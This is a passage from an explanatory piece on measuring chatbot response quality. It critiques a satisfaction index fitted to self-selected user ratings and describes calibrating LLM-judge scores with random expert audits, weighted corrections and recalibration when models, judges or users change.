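Zhao and colleagues say the effect on the targeted theme is smaller because the index corrects for self-selection. They also take the opposite signs in the second row as evidence of bias in the voluntary ratings. The index can correct for some selection. For example, if users rate incomplete answers more often than complete ones, it can restore the two kinds to their proper proportions.

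But the researchers fitted the index to self-selected ratings, so it predicts what a user who rates would click. This bias can make an update's effect on satisfaction look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose high-scoring responses satisfy 98% of users, lower-scoring ones satisfy 90%, and dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate. By the rating-rate formula, 83% of the ratings for the high-scoring responses will be positive, compared with 47% for the others. If an update replaces high-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones, the index will predict a fall of 36 points, although satisfaction falls by only eight. If the satisfaction rates were 80% and 60%, it would predict a fall of 16 points instead of 20.

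A simpler explanation for the small estimates is that the six scores may also be poor predictors of the ratings. If the scores had no relationship to the ratings, the model would predict the same rating for every response and the index would show no effect. A weak relationship pulls the estimate towards zero in the same way. The paper doesn't report how well the scores predict individual ratings, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between −0.362 and −0.029 comes from this.

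The other assumptions are doubtful too. The researchers argue that users neither knew nor chose which version they were using, but the mix of users or questions could still have changed between the two months. Surrogacy would fail if the update changed something users notice but the scores don't measure, such as tone or speed.

The direct estimates are not a reliable standard either. Across all 270 ratings, the share of thumbs-up fell from 17% to 15%. The direct estimate of +0.164 comes from a smaller sample of 134 questions and adjusts for the type of user and how long their company had used the service, so the disagreement in sign may depend partly on which questions the researchers included. Both methods indicate that the targeted theme got worse, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same kind of voluntary ratings.

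The index looks more useful for comparing versions before release. Zhao and colleagues had a revised chatbot answer the same March questions, so a change in the questions couldn't affect the comparison. The index predicted an improvement of 0.029 across all themes, with a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.054. Amazon would need an A/B test to validate that prediction, and ratings from users invited at random to check whether the index removes selection bias.

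### A calibration scheme for regular use

Developers should use random audits to set the level of any score they report. If the score measures task success, experts should label the responses. If it measures satisfaction, randomly invited users should provide the labels, and developers should adjust for those who don't reply.

User feedback is better used to decide what to investigate. If a product gives 10,000 responses a week and about 3% receive a thumbs-down, the weekly count would usually vary by chance between about 265 and 335, or more widely if a few users give many of the ratings. A count of 400 justifies an extra audit to find out whether the model, the users or the feedback buttons changed. The random audit is still needed in a normal week, because users may have missed a new fault.

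The developer can still include complaints in the calibration if the sampling probabilities are known. Each gap between label and judge then counts in proportion to the number of responses it represents:

estimate = (1/*N*) × [Σ *j*ᵢ over all responses + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *j*ᵢ)/πᵢ over reviewed responses]

Here *j*ᵢ is 1 if the judge approves response *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the experts do, and πᵢ is the response's probability of selection, as before. In the earlier audit example, experts reviewed all 300 responses with a thumbs-down and a random 97 of the other 9,700. Suppose the judge approved 9,050 of the 10,000 responses. Among those with a thumbs-down, it approved 150 and the experts approved 60, a difference of 90. Among the random 97, it approved 90 and the experts 92. Each of these 97 represents 100 responses, so the judge approved about 200 fewer of the 9,700 than the experts would have. The estimated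 number of responses the experts would approve is therefore 9,050 − 90 + 200 = 9,160, or 91.6%.

Without the weights, the correction would give 68%, because three-quarters of the reviewed responses had a thumbs-down. Extra expert time is again best used to enlarge the random part of the audit.

The sampling rule also has to stay fixed during the audit. If the developer keeps choosing new cases based on the labels so far, the standard formulas may no longer apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume sampling that doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer methods allow sampling that does. A simpler solution is to set the rule at the start of each month and keep it until the next.

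The calibration needs to be repeated when the product's model changes, because a judge may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points better, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points worse. A confusion-matrix correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any advantage for Gemma.

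The judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its *se* + *sp* − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 0 means that the judge can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Separate calibration with PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. When a judge is this poor, the developer should improve it or rely on human labels.

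Similar error rates offer some reassurance but don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the judge's accuracy differed between the two models by little enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

What the developer has to redo depends on what changed:

| Change | What to redo |
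|---|---|
| New version of the product's model | Label a new random sample of its responses |
| New judge, or new instructions for the judge | Run the judge again on the existing labelled responses |
| New users or topics | Label a new random sample, even if the model is the same |
| New rating buttons | Start a new baseline for the ratings and test any predictor of them again |

Replacing the judge is the change that takes the least work to handle, because the human labels describe the responses and remain valid. However, the labelled cases can't be ones the developer used to tune the new judge. A change of users is easier to overlook, but it was enough to make the attempt to recalibrate a judge in GAUGE fail.

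When the developer compares two versions on the same random requests, experts should label both sets of responses. Calibrating the judge's scores separately for each version prevents the judge's preference for one version's style from looking like an improvement.
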